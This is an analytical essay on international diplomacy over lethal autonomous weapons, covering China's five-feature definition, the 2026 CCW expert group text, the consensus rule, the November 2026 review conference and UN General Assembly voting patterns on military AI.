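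Mako also examines what China means by human control. Military lawyers distinguish between a person "in the loop", who approves each attack, and a person "on the loop", who watches the machine and can intervene. Although China's delegates insist that a weapon must always stay under human control, Mako concludes that their framing is closer to supervision than to approval, because a weapon that people can suspend at any time may still choose its own targets until somebody suspends it. The distinction matters most with fast weapons. The crew of an automatic gun has a few seconds to notice a mistake, and the right to intervene is of little use if nobody can exercise it in time. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a person supervised the weapon but did not decide to attack.

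None of this is unique to China. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the GGE's last session that human control should not mean constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Mako compares China's secrecy with that of other major powers. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China must review the legality of new weapons, but it publishes very little about its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how its military applies the phrase "human control" in practice.

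Chinese delegates reject the criticism. They have told researchers in interviews that the definition is not narrow and that they expect weapons of this kind to appear soon, notably from the United States. If they believe this, the proposal makes sense as an early attempt to stop a dangerous weapon, much as states banned blinding lasers before many armies had them. The ban would also restrain a rival, so the delegates' account is consistent with both a concern for safety and a wish for strategic advantage.

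The forecast is hard to accept as stated. Weapons that learn, or that operators cannot recall after launch, are plausible. A weapon that has these features and also kills regardless of its target is much less so, because it would endanger the army that released it. American policy is also at odds with the forecast. If a system cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires it to break off or ask its operator for further input. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, but no government has announced a programme for a weapon with all five features.

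If China mainly fears machines that nobody can stop and that change in unexpected ways, it could answer its critics by dropping indiscriminate killing from the conditions a weapon must meet to be banned. The ban would then cover both swarms in the table, and China would lose only the freedom to build weapons it says it fears. It has kept the condition since 2018, which is some evidence for the critics' reading.

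China's proposal is weaker evidence of deceit, because China has been fairly open about wanting to keep useful weapons. It wrote in the 2022 paper that general prohibitions might undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and that a weapon which is autonomous at only some stages of an attack need not be indiscriminate. Both points are reasonable. They support a narrower ban than the ICRC's, but they don't explain why the ban should cover only weapons with all five features.

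### The text of September 2026

While China was repeating its criteria, the GGE was drafting a different definition. On the afternoon of Friday 4 September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group finished the definition that night. In den Bosch later gave the date of adoption as 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

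The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. That is the entire membership of the CCW, according to Italy's disarmament representation (2026). The text was not yet public when the minister spoke, but UNODA now lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

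Delegates argued about the definition, in paragraph 25, until the last day. Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) quotes the main clause they were considering on 31 August. The clause closely followed the December 2025 draft, except that "functionally integrated" now described the technological components instead of the whole combination of weapons and components. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, South Africa asked for the words "positively identify", to require more certainty about the target. The United States disliked "functionally integrated" and wanted to specify that the weapon engages its target "with lethal force".

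The American position on lethality was close to that of China, which had argued in 2022 that the talks should cover only weapons with a lethal payload. France objected that humanitarian law does not define lethality, and it wanted to include weapons that destroy objects as well as those that kill people. The chair held the paragraph back on 3 September for more work. When he returned to it the next day, he mentioned a sub-paragraph on the weapon's effects but did not mention lethal force.

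As the chair explained it, the definition has little in common with China's list, because a weapon need not be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. The four weapons in the table get the same classification as under the ICRC definition. The gun, the munition and both swarms are autonomous weapons because each chooses from a class of targets. The drone is not, because its operator determined the specific target.

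The chair wrote the text, but its main ideas were older. The Pentagon and the ICRC had for years described autonomous weapons as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, found that the first version the group discussed in August 2024 was broadly in line with the scope the ICRC had proposed. The ICRC called the July 2026 draft of the paragraph a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to weaken it.

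The paragraph also resembled the United States' own thinking. Although the chair tied classification to capability, a weapon falls outside the definition when people pick its specific target. The missile in the American example of 2020 can recognise tanks whether or not a person has picked one out, but it would count as an autonomous weapon only when nobody had. So in practice the definition depends partly on how an army uses a weapon, as the American one does. Türkiye too had insisted on keeping the exclusion in full.

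A definition this broad is easier for military powers to accept because it prohibits nothing by itself. France made this point on 31 August, saying that paragraph 25 defines the subject while other paragraphs contain the prohibitions and restrictions. China's five features are more comparable to those prohibitions than to the definition. The group did adopt the two-tier structure that China had supported in 2022, but the ICRC had recommended prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest a year earlier.

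Nigeria's delegate summarised the draft as prohibiting weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently anticipate and limit, and weapons that armies cannot otherwise use lawfully. Any one of these grounds is enough, whereas China's test prohibits an unpredictable weapon only if it is also lethal, autonomous, unstoppable and indiscriminate. The draft treated an operator's ability to deactivate a weapon in time as a separate safeguard, so a state could not justify an unstoppable weapon by showing that it was accurate.

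In the last days a few states had much of the detail removed. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He explained, according to the United Nations' transcript of that session, that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also dropped ethical considerations, references to design and development, and the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and does not mention China.

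The cuts nevertheless left the report closer to China's 2018 proposal to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. The ICRC, by contrast, had asked for a rule against both developing and using weapons that target people. The July draft contained no such rule, and Human Rights Watch does not list one among the final report's achievements.

The broad definition came from the chair, who built on language that the ICRC and the Pentagon already used, and the late deletions came from a few states, including the United States and Russia. China's five-part test did not prevail, but China did not have to defend it to avoid stricter rules because other states were already resisting them. China also escaped much of the blame. In the Geo News report, Lex International, a foundation in Geneva, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, but not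 China.

A week after the talks, at a meeting to prepare for the November review conference, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. China welcomed the GGE's report and asked for a next mandate that was "mutually acceptable" and reached by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting. China did not say whether the mandate should be to negotiate. It had given up little by accepting the broad definition. As Türkiye pointed out before the report's adoption, paragraph 25 is only descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings, so China can still bring back its five features if treaty negotiations begin.

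## The claim that no new treaty is needed, and the consensus rule that protects it

China could stay in the background in Geneva because the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a treaty openly. Their case is that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the first day of the November review conference. India and Türkiye support the American preference for guidelines over a treaty, as Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September. In its fullest form the argument runs:

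1. International humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons.
2. Autonomy can make attacks more precise, which spares civilians.
3. A ban would give up that benefit.
4. National rules and voluntary guidelines are therefore enough.

### What existing law leaves open

Every CCW member accepts the first step of the argument, that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2019 they endorsed it as one of eleven guiding principles for the GGE. Under this principle, an army that lets a machine attack civilians breaks the law just as it would if soldiers did the shooting.

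States disagree about what the law requires of the person who launches the weapon. A commander who sends a loitering munition to find any tank in a valley must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but the law doesn't specify how long the weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. The ICRC argues that these legal duties fall on people, and that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. It therefore wants rules limiting the targets, duration and area of such attacks. American delegates have replied that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and setting. That is reasonable, since a missile searching for warships in empty ocean needs less supervision than one searching for trucks near a town.

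But the American reply also weakens the claim that existing law is enough. If the answer depends on each commander's judgement, armies will reach different answers, and outsiders will struggle to show that anyone has broken the law. The written rules also vary between states. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which spells out the duty to take precautions and requires legal reviews of new weapons, binds Russia but not the United States, Israel or India. Those three accept some of its rules as customary law, and the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

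Supporters of a treaty can also point to the CCW's protocols on blinding lasers and landmines. States wrote them even though general humanitarian law already applied to those weapons, and nobody now treats them as redundant. Opponents can answer that autonomy is harder to regulate than a laser, because it is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes through a software update. This is a good reason to draft carefully, but it doesn't show that the present law is complete.

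### Whether autonomy makes attacks more precise

In March 2018 the United States gave the GGE a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons technology. The paper described munitions that disarm themselves, software that shows commanders where civilians are, better forecasts of the damage a strike will do, automated target selection, and machines that reduce soldiers' need to fire back immediately. Israel has told the group that such weapons could aim more precisely and reduce harm to bystanders. Russia argued in a 2019 paper that automated weapons avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

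These benefits are plausible, and armies already have some of them, but most don't require a weapon to choose its own target. A person can use a map of civilians or a damage forecast to choose the target, and a shell that disarms itself after missing doesn't choose one. Of the American examples, only automated target selection clearly depends on the ability that defines an autonomous weapon. A treaty limited to that ability could still allow the others.

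The word "precision" also covers both guidance, which is hitting the object aimed at, and recognition, which is identifying whether that object is a lawful target. Better guidance helps when a person has picked the right vehicle and jamming then cuts the radio link. But if the software has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier, better guidance makes the weapon more likely to kill the children on board.

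A machine that recognises targets better than soldiers do could still increase the total harm, because cheap and fast attacks tempt armies to attack more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers carry out 100 strikes and wrongly hit civilians in 10 of them. A machine that errs in only 5% of strikes but carries out 300 would wrongly hit civilians in 15. If it carried out only 100, the number would fall to 5, and the American argument would be right. The total harm therefore depends on both the error rate and how armies use the capacity they gain, and there is little public evidence on either.

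### What a ban would give up

The third step is strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which would include the guns that protect ships from missiles. Campaigners asked for something close to such a ban in the early years of the Geneva talks. But the GGE's 2026 draft would have prohibited some weapons and regulated the rest, and the ICRC's proposal leaves both the ship-defence gun and the tank-hunting munition legal.

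Under the ICRC's rules, states would give up autonomous weapons that target people. The precision argument is hardest to sustain for these weapons, because the software would have to detect that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. A government may still worry that each review conference would add to a modest protocol's list of forbidden weapons. That is a legitimate reason for caution, though under the consensus rule any member could block an addition.

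### American rules as the alternative

The United States has done more than most countries to show what national rules might look like. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first published in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not prohibit any class of weapon. Senior officials must approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although some defensive weapons are exempt and the Pentagon can waive the review in an emergency.

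In February 2023 the State Department offered other governments a similar approach, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of military AI, test it, train its users, reduce unintended bias and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

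The declaration suited Washington because American officials wrote it, no rival could block it, and it largely matched what the Pentagon was already doing. The United States got credit for leadership without having to change much. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons, which probably makes it broader in that respect than a CCW protocol would be. Governments can endorse it and still seek a treaty, as Austria, which has worked for one for years, has done. Its weakness is that nobody checks whether governments keep their promises, and a government can abandon them without breaking any law.

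The United States did discuss rules in Geneva, and in 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles based on existing law. The articles would have prohibited autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully, and they listed limits on targets, duration and area as ways to comply with the law.

American policy changed after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. In June 2026 he signed a memo that sped up the military's adoption of AI, ordered an update of the weapons directive and barred companies from disabling models the military had deployed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The Pentagon had 90 days to update the directive, until early September, but had published nothing by the end of that month, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).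 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive because people could not agree on what its term "autonomous weapons" means.

A senior diplomat in Geneva told Le Poidevin in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft, although one diplomat took this as a sign that it wanted to reach consensus. On the last day of the GGE's session, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the requirements of predictability and reliability, as well as a provision that people must review targets identified by AI before an attack. The UN had switched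 off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts in the room, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

凤凰网 noted that several of the deleted provisions resembled rules in the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States was opposing internationally some of what it still required of its own military. It may have wanted to avoid new commitments while it rewrote the directive. Its lawyers may also have expected American courts, journalists and allies to hold the United States to a text that its rivals would ignore. That objection would be sincere even if it is mistaken. Both explanations weaken the fourth step of the argument. Other countries cannot rely on the existing American weapons rules if one president can order new ones within 90 days.

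### Russia's objections

Russia has put more weight on the argument that a ban would be premature. It told the GGE in 2017 that the main problem with the discussion was the lack of working examples of such weapons, and that people understood them too poorly to justify a preventive ban. It added that civilian and military autonomous systems use the same technologies and are hard to tell apart. In later papers it objected to sorting weapons into good and bad to suit one group of states, its version of the complaint that rules would be discriminatory.

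The claim that rules were premature had some force in 2017 but has less now. Activists say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Newsday, 2026). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) refers to reports linking autonomous weapons to civilian deaths in Ukraine. The argument also leaves only a short period for agreeing on rules, because a state can call them premature before the weapons exist and too great a sacrifice once its army depends on the weapons.

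Identical rules can burden states very unequally, so the complaint about discrimination deserves a fair hearing. But it doesn't explain why Russia refused even to negotiate in November 2026, since in a negotiation by consensus it could have rejected any clause that singled it out, and the final text too. Russia may have feared the political momentum that negotiations create. Its delegation may also have lacked the authority to agree. According to Løvold, whose employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, the head of the delegation insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

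### How an objection becomes a veto

The CCW decides by consensus, so a government that thinks existing law is enough can block a new treaty there by withholding its agreement. If decisions were made by vote, it would have to persuade other states. When states reach no decision, existing law stays as it is, which is the outcome opponents of a new treaty say they want.

Supporters of a treaty can also refuse a weak text, but they gain nothing by doing so. If the review conference had ended without agreement, the GGE would have had no mandate to continue. The supporters therefore had the weaker bargaining position and made most of the concessions, even though they were a large majority.

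The opponents' influence starts with the GGE's mandate, which sets out what the group of experts is to produce. Under the 2023 mandate, the group was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This let supporters of a treaty and supporters of guidelines work on the same text while disagreeing about its purpose. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, still far short of consensus.

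A state can also object to procedure. Many international bodies settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW does not, so one delegation can hold up the agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW was once an aspiration but is now required for any action, and that this invites "strategic exploitation".

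The consensus rule has a respectable purpose. A protocol matters most if the countries that build the weapons join it, and they are more likely to take part in talks where they cannot be outvoted. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Consensus keeps such countries in the talks but also lets them limit what the talks produce.

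### The Seventh Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a new protocol. Løvold set out their plan for a group open to all members to meet in Geneva for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. The proposal asked negotiators to build on the elements that the GGE had agreed in September and listed no prohibitions, so opponents could not say that it decided the protocol's content in advance.

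On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the subject, circulated a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States and Russia had already made clear that they preferred open-ended "discussions" and voluntary "guidelines". Belgium warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with new threats.

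The first obstacle was Russia's demand to restrict when observers could speak, which had little to do with autonomous weapons. Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold reported that a Russian representative complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer in this forum". Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any member reported a breach.

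Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that it would let one delegation overrule the president of the conference. Britain complained that moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also objected to the conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty were on different sides of this dispute.

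Russia had made the same demands the week before at two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, and both ended without adopting an agenda. This suggests that its grievance against the EU was genuine and not invented to stop the talks on autonomous weapons. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that many delegations in arms control forums found the EU hypocritical because it spoke strongly about Ukraine and said relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. Still, the dispute gave Russia a way to obstruct the conference before anyone had discussed a treaty.

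On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). According to Rauf, the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week. On Tuesday Pakistan said the conference faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

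A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported a stricter one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, delegations had put every operative part of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. They were also arguing about whether a protocol would create new rules or mainly "clarify" and "codify" existing law. Delegations had thus carried the claim that existing law suffices from the debate over whether to have a treaty into the draft treaty.

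The text changed several times between Friday afternoon and Saturday morning. These are some of its versions, with the old mandate and the October proposals for comparison.

| Text | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| GGE mandate of 2023 | Consider and formulate, by consensus | Elements of an instrument, its nature left open |
| Seven states, October 2026 | Negotiate | A protocol |
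| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Final decision, Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty. The pro-treaty states dropped the term and then, in stages, gave up the commitment to a protocol. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were out of the text. Løvold attributes the last refusals to Russia alone, but says the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week.

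The governments agreed to work on the instrument through 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it will be binding, as the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Переговоры ООН по автономному оружию завершились без обязывающих ограничений* (2026). A later CCW meeting could still adopt the result as a protocol, but again only by consensus.

Newsday reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see it positively or negatively. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026. The coalition Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought states had merely put off the decision for two more years. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*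 (2026), a statement by its chair Max Tegmark, called the agreement "empty" and blamed the consensus principle.

The wording partly supports Nakamitsu, because the 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and sets a target date. But the campaigners are right on the more important point, because the decision does not require the instrument to prohibit or restrict anything. Voluntary guidelines that restated existing law would satisfy the mandate, and Russia and the United States can each block the instrument at the end.

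Neither Løvold nor Newsday names Britain, France or Germany among the states that weakened the text. Britain and France rejected negotiations in 2018 and may since have changed their minds. But under the consensus rule, a government with milder doubts had no need to voice them once Russia had refused in public, so its silence is poor evidence that it supports a treaty.

### Who gains from delay

States that are already building or using autonomous weapons gain most from delay, because they can keep developing them and then argue from experience that the weapons are too useful to restrict. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and by 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Russia is fighting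 a war in which both sides depend heavily on drones, so a rule that takes effect after the war would hamper it less than one that takes effect now. The same is true of Ukraine, although it is the country under attack.

The September deletions could matter even for software that is not an autonomous weapon. American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by IANS. A person may have approved each attack, but a widely accepted sentence requiring people to review targets identified by AI would have given critics a standard for asking how carefully anyone had checked a list that long.

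Not every drone casualty can be blamed on the failed talks, though. Deen lists attacks in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people over one weekend, ten of them children. If people piloted those drones and chose the targets, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the attacks, which already fell under the duty not to attack civilians. Tegmark's statement that "slaughterbots" are killing innocent civilians is more specific, but it comes from a campaign and gives no figures.

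Even under the seven states' plan, negotiators would not have finished a draft until 2027, and states would then have had to adopt and ratify it. So the November decision probably did not take away protection that civilians would otherwise have had in 2027. It may do more harm later, if Russia or the United States refuses again in 2028, when more armies own these weapons and have more to lose from a rule.

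Delay is also risky for the leading powers. Cheap autonomous weapons will spread beyond the states that developed them, and an armed group that copies one can use it against American or Russian troops. Armed groups do not sign CCW protocols, but rules on transfers could make the weapons harder for them to obtain. A government that expects to stay ahead may still discount the danger, or may think a treaty would do nothing to stop such groups.

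The majority's best leverage is that it could take the issue to another forum. Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The Future of Life Institute likewise asked frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

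## What votes in the UN General Assembly reveal

In Geneva in November 2026, a government with doubts about a treaty could stay quiet and let Russia reject it. Staying quiet is harder in the General Assembly, where delegations vote yes, vote no or abstain, and the UN publishes the result. The Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has since voted on military AI in general and on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It has also adopted some broader AI resolutions without a vote.

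### The totals

The numbers below are votes for, votes against and abstentions, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly (the plenary).

| Subject | Year | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | 163 in favour | – |
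| Military AI | 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| Military AI | 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

The 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

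Comparing committee votes with plenary votes produces false trends. Between 2023 and 2024, support for the autonomous-weapons resolution fell by three votes in the committee and rose by 14 in the plenary. Human Rights Watch welcomed a "record number" of votes in favour in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), which was true of the plenary.

Attendance probably explains much of the change in yes votes between committee and plenary. The 2023 resolution lost 12 yes votes in the plenary, which voted on 22 December, the last Friday before Christmas. The 2024 resolution gained five. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the gain to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. These states are unlikely to have changed their policies on autonomous weapons in the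 four weeks between the votes. A change of five or ten yes votes therefore means little by itself, and the lists of states that voted no or abstained are more useful.

### How eight states voted

The next table compares the first plenary vote on autonomous weapons with the three AI votes of 1 December 2025.

| State | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | Nuclear command, 2025 |
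|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Not against |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Not against |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not against |
| Israel | Abstained | No | No | No |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not against |

Most of the yes entries are inferences. UN press releases, such as *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), usually list the states that voted no or abstained, so any other state either voted yes or was absent. India is an exception, because its delegate told the committee that India had voted for both resolutions. For nuclear command, the press release lists only the states that voted no, so "not against" could mean a yes vote, an abstention or an absence.

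In the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, the United States voted yes and Russia no, while Israel, Iran and Ukraine abstained.

The votes of the United States and India moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025, but their views on a treaty changed much less. According to the automatic record published by UN Transcripts, India's delegate credited the sponsors with trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. The American delegate voted no and said much the same about the CCW. In September 2026 the campaigners at Lex International named both countries as key opponents of negotiations.

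Support for negotiating in the CCW is a poor guide to how a state will vote. Britain told the committee, on behalf of 15 countries, that any future negotiations had to take place in the CCW and must not prejudge their outcome, according to UN Transcripts. None of the 15 voted against the resolution in the plenary. Poland and Türkiye abstained, and the rest are not listed among the abstentions or the votes against. China used the same argument to explain an abstention, and Israel used it to explain a vote against.

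Sponsor lists also need checking. The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) includes China and Russia among the "additional sponsors", which is almost certainly a clerical error. Russia voted against the resolution, and China abstained, as did Nicaragua, which is on the same list. The list also includes Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela, which can hardly have joined later because the General Assembly's original draft already carried their names. China and Russia are missing both from that draft and from the list of 31 co-sponsors in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

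### Why the United States changed its vote on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea first proposed a resolution on military AI in 2024, and the United States voted for it. When they brought it back in 2025, the United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

The main addition in 2025 was a plan for three days of informal talks in Geneva, open to all states and to companies, academics and campaigners. The UN secretariat put the cost at about $78,000. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors had no fixed endpoint in mind, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

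The American delegation said in its explanation of vote that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would be a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. It also objected to references to international human rights law. It said the United States already set the "gold standard" for using AI and would gladly discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

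Three days of talks can't control anything, so the objection only makes sense as a worry about what might follow. That worry has some basis, since the CCW's work on autonomous weapons also began with a few informal meetings, and twelve years later most of the participants wanted a treaty. But a government that objects to initial talks because of where they might lead is objecting to regulation, or to the UN, more than to anything in the text.

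The dangers of military AI had not shrunk in the year between the two votes, and the American delegation did not say they had. What had changed was the government. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the vote to President Trump's talk of a "race" for global dominance in AI, and to technology executives who say that even mild international controls would hold them back. (Klare gives the committee result as 166–5–5, but the chair announced 163–5–5.)

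In terms of the earlier model of safety gains and drawbacks, the new administration seems to see much greater drawbacks to UN involvement. The vote can't show whether its estimate of the danger has also changed.

The reversal also does not show that the 2024 yes vote was insincere, since a different administration cast it. A yes vote in the Assembly is evidence only of what the government in office was willing to support that autumn, so it can soon be out of date.

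Votes on landmines in the same session show that a state can also change its position while its concern stays the same. Finland and Lithuania, which were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines, abstained on a resolution supporting it. Both said they still shared its humanitarian aims, but they now thought it riskier to do without mines. Finland pointed to its border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and Lithuania said it could not accept limits that Russia did not observe. The United States cited no comparable change in its security when it explained its vote on military AI.

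The United States feared that the UN would take control of American technology. Russia opposed the same resolution for almost the opposite reason, fearing that the West would write its own standards into UN documents. Its delegate said the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, which humanitarian law does not contain and not all states accept. Both governments rejected the references to human rights law and disliked the planned talks, which Russia thought the UN could hold elsewhere at no extra cost.

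Mexico voted yes even though it shared part of Russia's complaint. It objected that states had never agreed on what "responsible" use meant, and that the sponsors were deciding this in advance. But Mexico also wanted a clear reference to human control, which it said some states were resisting. Egypt also voted yes and asked for stronger language. So the 163 states that supported the draft in committee included some that found it too weak. They also included India, which abstained on the paragraphs about human rights law because it thought they went too far.

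### Six nuclear powers against a text on human control

The resolution on nuclear weapons produced a very different result, with 44 abstentions in the plenary. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command and communicate with nuclear forces, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Nine states voted no. Six of them were Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, which make up two-thirds of the states that have nuclear weapons or that experts believe have them. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have none.

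These governments are very unlikely to want machines to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of that decision, and President Biden had agreed on the same principle with President Xi in November 2024.

The resolution goes further than those promises because it covers the whole network around the decision to use a weapon, not just the decision itself. A government could leave that decision to humans and still use AI to sort satellite warnings or route messages, and it might not want the Assembly making demands about such systems. The three Western powers also usually oppose resolutions that press them to disarm, and this one mentions the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

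A state could vote no for these reasons without wanting automated launches. But the wider scope addresses a real danger. Klare reports that some experts, including former military officials, worry that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch decision. A president who personally decided to launch because of a mistaken warning from an AI system would still have kept the 2022 promise.

China, India and Pakistan did not vote no. The rule would affect them too, so having a nuclear arsenal does not by itself explain the no votes. China may also have seen an advantage in not joining opponents such as the United States and Russia, but its vote alone can't show whether this mattered.

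### Rivals who vote alike

If states used these resolutions mainly against their rivals, rivals should usually end up on opposite sides. They often don't.

Israel and Iran both abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. In 2025 Iran abstained again and Israel voted no. Israel objected that the new text implied that the work of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) would lead to a legal framework, which was not in the group's mandate. Iran thought the text was unclear about which weapons it covered and worried that it extended beyond lethal ones. China similarly complained that the resolution kept overlooking lethality. On military AI, Iran added that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies. Although Israel and Iran have fought each other directly, each saw something in the autonomous weapons resolution that might restrict it.

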